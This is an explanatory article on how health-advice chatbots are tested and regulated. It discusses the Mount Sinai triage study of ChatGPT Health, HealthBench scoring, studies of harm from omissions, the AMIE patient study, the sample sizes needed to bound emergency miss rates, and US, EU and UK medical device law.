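The alert banner appeared in 17% of answers when the person had thought of a method, 24% when the person had active suicidal thoughts without a method, and 6% when the thoughts were passive. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the data don't really support that. With only seven scenarios, these differences mean little, and the researchers told the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship with severity. Mount Sinai's press release also mentions "specific plans for self-harm", but the vignettes described fleeting thoughts. Still, the alert's absence from most conversations about suicide is a serious fault even if the pattern is random. The test counted only the banner, so some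 answers without it may still have urged the person to get help. The Sydney group could not check this result because the banner is part of the product, not the underlying models.

A chatbot's stated confidence would not have helped users spot the errors. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 under-triaged emergencies came with a high confidence rating, but so did 95.6% of all rated answers.

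### A test unlike ordinary use

In this dispute, the distribution shift came from an unusually artificial test. OpenAI had built ChatGPT Health for conversations, but the Mount Sinai prompt gave it a complete case in medical language, barred it from asking questions and required it to answer with a letter. A user at home would probably provide fewer facts, which could make the advice worse, but could also answer questions, which could make it better. The vignettes don't show which effect is larger.

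The replication measured the effects of wording and answer format, but all four of its formats ended after the model's first reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this the most important gap in both their work and Mount Sinai's. They propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model could ask questions and still get the same case every time. Comparing such a conversation with the original prompt, in the same version of ChatGPT Health, would show how much of the 52% came from the format.

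Such a test would now have to use a different product. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI began offering Health in ChatGPT, which runs on newer models, to adults across the United States. OpenAI reports in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, had become better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing information. It also reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, so most of the health advice they got from ChatGPT did not come from the product that Mount Sinai tested.

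## How health advice from general-purpose models is tested and regulated, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's progress in recognizing urgent cases to better models and physician-led evaluation. The company's best-known public test of this kind is HealthBench, which it released in May 2025.

### HealthBench

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations were synthetically generated or came from people deliberately trying to make models fail, and that OpenAI selected them for difficulty. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, describes the HealthBench conversations as largely model-generated. Each conversation ends with a message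 from the user, and the tested model writes one reply.

The 262 physicians who worked on the test wrote 48,562 criteria for good replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might require the reply to include a necessary fact or avoid jargon. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the score compares the points earned with the maximum:

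score = points for criteria met ÷ maximum possible points

Under this rule, a reply can make up for a dangerous omission by meeting other criteria. Suppose someone describes a possible stroke, and the criteria give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 20 points for everything else. A reply that meets every criterion except the one about the ambulance scores 67%.

Doctors often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the benchmark's physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. That is a lot, since 77% of the judgements were passes and two doctors passing replies at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine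 medical uncertainty had no effect. As a grader, GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as often as they agree with each other, so a better automatic grader would not solve this problem.

*GAPS* (2025) makes the related criticism that HealthBench doesn't formally link its criteria to medical evidence. A doctor decided what each criterion was worth, and a reader can't check that decision against a guideline.

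HealthBench also has a worst-case measure. OpenAI asked each model the same question 16 times and looked at the lowest score, which TechRound reports could be a third below the average. The measure is useful for triage because a person usually asks once and may get the bad reply. If a model answers a question unsafely 5% of the time, 16 runs have a 56% chance of including at least one unsafe answer. But a low score can come from several missing details as easily as from a missed emergency.

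In a chart of earlier results from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and the later model o3 scored 59.8%. On criteria that at least two physicians validated, all seven models in the chart scored between 83% and 93%, so much of the difference in the main score probably comes from finer points.

Newer scores adjust for length, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* lists a top score of 57.0, from OpenAI's June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6, and LLM Reference lists 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol on a harder subset. These scores aren't comparable with the older ones, so they don't show that progress has stopped.

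OpenAI's successor test, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' use of chatbots. About a third of its examples come from physicians deliberately trying to make models fail, according to the abstract on Wizwand. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists a score of 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs on GPT-5.4, and 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone. Both did better than the physicians who wrote the comparison answers with unlimited time and web access. The 11-point gap between two products with the same underlying model is a good reason to test the product people use.

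Neither test includes a person who has to act on the reply. In the Oxford trial, many participants failed to use correct information from a chatbot. HealthBench would have given the chatbot credit for that information.

### Harm from what models leave out

An average score can hide a rare reply that would injure someone, so other researchers measure potential harm directly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions.

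*IatroBench* (2026) found that omissions were a larger problem than wrong recommendations. The six models it tested had average harm scores of 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and at most 0.61 for wrong recommendations. A Claude Opus model had the lowest omission score, but Opus also graded the answers, so that ranking needs an independent check.

Both results suggest that testing only for false statements will miss most of the danger. Neither gives an error rate for the public, though. Wu and colleagues' cases came from doctors, who know what information a specialist needs.

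### Audits of answers to public questions

Audits that made the news in 2026 reported very different error rates, largely because their questions and definitions of error differed. In the most widely reported one, published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions in February 2025. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

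The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, on topics such as stem cells and athletic performance. They acknowledged that this may have overstated how common bad answers are, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, a concern because people often ask chatbots such questions. The audit did not test whether chatbots can identify who needs an ambulance.

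BMJ Group also said in its release that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the five did not differ significantly in quality. The 29 probably includes answers that were only somewhat problematic.

Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reported in 2026 that chatbots were nearly 76% accurate on everyday health questions. The figure comes from a contest that Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues ran at the university in autumn 2024 and described in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025). Thirty-four people submitted 212 answers, mostly from Gemini 1.5 Pro, to real or imagined health concerns. One physician graded each answer from 0 to 5, and a 3 for validity counted as accurate.

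By the same kind of threshold, about a third of the answers were potentially harmful. However, the contest offered $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, which gave people a reason to look for bad answers, though it also offered prizes for the best ones. According to Penn State's release, the chatbots' error rate was roughly double that of physicians, but no physicians answered the contest questions.

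*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues found that 5% to 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes failures in what appears to be the same study, including advising that infants be given water and omitting emergency precautions about miscarriage. These failures are more like triage errors than a wrong answer about nutrition would be.

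Newer models did better in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a small audit of chatbot answers to questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. None of ChatGPT 5.5's answers were inaccurate, though there were only 11.

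Chatbots can also mislead people through the sources they recommend. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that six chatbots, when asked about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, directed people to potentially misleading information from private clinics. Clinics sell stem cell treatments for these conditions. A grader who reads only the chatbot's answer could miss this problem.

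### Google's study with 98 patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's test of AMIE, a conversational system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. AMIE ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with special instructions but no additional medical training. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice completed a chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment, and 98 attended the appointment.

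A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was at risk. No physician had to stop a chat, but on three occasions one spoke to the patient to rule out a possible emergency, clarify when to seek emergency care or correct a mistake about a date. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

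The study could not show whether AMIE would miss an emergency, because clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two such patients still started a chat, because the reason recorded for their appointment was not what they wanted to discuss.

Three doctors reviewed the patients' charts eight weeks after the appointments to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE's list had included the right diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. But the doctors treating the patients could read AMIE's list, so the final diagnoses were not fully independent of it. If a doctor accepted AMIE's suggestion, that could make AMIE look right. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had read the list, the doctor thought it had definitely or probably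 changed what they did. AMIE's accuracy remained high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, which suggests that this effect was not large.

The supervising physician also spoke to each patient immediately after the chat and corrected any errors, so nobody can tell what the patients would have done on AMIE's advice alone. Google's parent company paid for the study, and the researchers replaced the underlying model after 50 chats because it was too slow. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can take a useful history before an appointment, but much weaker evidence about unsupervised triage.

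### How many emergencies a test needs

Finding no errors is reassuring only if the test had enough independent cases. If a chatbot misses a proportion *p* of emergencies, its chance of missing none in *n* independent emergencies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well except when *n* is very small, so the table uses the exact formula.

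| Independent emergencies, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies takes about 300 different cases, even if it makes no mistakes. If it misses one, the number rises to about 475. No chats were stopped in Boston, but that result is compatible with a true stopping rate of about 3%.

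Each group needs its own 300 cases, so a developer would need 900 to support the same claim for light, medium and dark skin. A case can also count towards an age or language group, but only if the developer has planned the sample so that every group is large enough.

Asking about one case 16 times doesn't provide 16 independent cases. With *k* answers per case and a correlation of *r* between answers to the same case, the effective number of cases is roughly:

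effective number = total answers ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health answered correctly all 128 times it was asked about four textbook emergencies, 32 times each. If those answers had been independent, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 2.3%. If answers about the same emergency had a correlation of 0.5, the 128 answers would be equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the limit would be 32%. If all answers about the same emergency were bound to agree, they would be equivalent to only four.

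Repeated answers are still useful for measuring consistency, as HealthBench's worst-case measure does, but they don't show how a model handles illnesses that aren't in the test. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, has 1,100 tasks based on only 100 original cases, so the researchers resampled related tasks together when they calculated uncertainty.

Collecting 300 emergencies should be feasible for a large developer. If 1% of health queries concern an emergency, a random sample of 30,000 would contain about 300. Finding out which ones were emergencies is the expensive part, because it requires contacting people or checking their medical records.

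Even a 1% miss rate may be too high for a product this widely used. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users had an emergency, missing 1% would mean 2,300 missed emergencies a week.

### A staged test

A developer could test a health chatbot in stages, starting with the cheapest and fixing any serious problems before continuing. The table compares each stage with the closest work that developers have published.

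| Stage | What it requires | Closest published work by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Record the model, instructions and settings, and keep them unchanged | Google named the models in its Boston study but switched partway through |
| Sample real queries | Choose cases at random from what people ask, with extra emergencies | Google's Fitbit study used people's own symptoms |
| Keep the original input | Use people's own words and photos, and count unusable ones | The Fitbit study kept their words but excluded chats with too little information |
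| Report each group | Give results by skin tone, age, language and other relevant groups | No general-purpose chatbot study described here had enough emergencies in each group |
| Record behaviour | Compare people's first plan, their plan after the advice and the care they seek | Ada Health did this for a small share of its users in Portugal |
| Follow outcomes after release | Look for missed emergencies, including among people who stayed at home | Google checked charts after eight weeks, but in a supervised study before release |

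Holding a model's version constant is hard. OpenAI notes in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from scores it published earlier. The amount of computation a model uses also matters. For an August 2026 update, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect most use, and capability tests at the highest. A health score from the highest setting might overstate the quality of the advice most people get.

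With the second and third stages in place, researchers could compare the usual benchmark cases with matched real queries and have doctors judge both sets.

Researchers could measure a chatbot's effect on behaviour by randomly assigning people to use either the chatbot or whatever they would normally use. The first trials should be supervised, as in Boston, so that someone can intervene before a participant follows dangerous advice. After release, medical records would be more useful than satisfaction surveys, since someone whose emergency was missed may be unable to answer a survey.

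### The argument for access

Developers argue that waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. Brodeur and colleagues introduce AMIE by citing a worsening shortage of primary care doctors in almost every country. Amulya Yadav, one of the Penn State researchers, said in KTVU's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* that chatbots could be valuable for people without access to a doctor. But he advised the public to be very cautious about using them for self-diagnosis.

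The argument has some merit, because a chatbot that is worse than a doctor may still be better than nothing. Even the worst model in Wu and colleagues' study created less potential for severe harm than doing nothing. But someone with internet access can also search the web, and participants in the Oxford trial chose the right level of care about as often by searching as with a chatbot.

The people in the Boston study already had a doctor, an appointment and a laptop or desktop computer, so the results may not apply in places where doctors are few and different diseases are common. Over-triage may also do more harm there. "See a doctor within 24 hours" is cautious advice in Boston, but someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic could lose wages by following it for a minor illness. The access argument is therefore a good reason to run trials in such places, with local alternatives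 as the comparison.

### Medical device law

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A general-purpose chatbot usually does not count, even if millions of people ask it about symptoms, but the same model could if a company sold it for detecting melanoma.

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is a product intended for uses such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer the intended use from labels, advertising and other statements by the maker. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" closely follows the law's wording. But OpenAI also promotes its models' ability to recognize when someone needs urgent care, which is harder to separate from a medical purpose.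 A disclaimer is evidence of intended use, but it doesn't settle the question if the maker's other claims contradict it.

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals from device regulation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on such software and on low-risk wellness products. The exemption still doesn't cover software that advises patients, so a company selling a chatbot specifically for triaging the public can't rely on it.

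The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and statements, so general-purpose software is not a medical device merely because people use it in health care. Medical device software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher. A user can show the same mole to SkinVision, which needed approval for its CE mark, and to a general-purpose chatbot that never went through that process. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including its classification of software.

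British law also uses intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device. Johan Ordish of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims. A model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. The agency's guidance says that a "not a medical device" disclaimer is unacceptable if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care during 2026.

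Products designed for health have made these distinctions harder to apply. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives users a dedicated space for medical records. That looks more like a product with a medical purpose than an ordinary chatbot does, even if both use the same model. OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK at launch, possibly because of medical device law, privacy law or both.

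A company can still be sued over a product that falls outside device law. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and their complaints include claims that it gave dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Like the Federal Trade Commission's 2015 cases against the skin cancer apps, the suits concern what a company told the public about its product, but the states are challenging a much broader claim.
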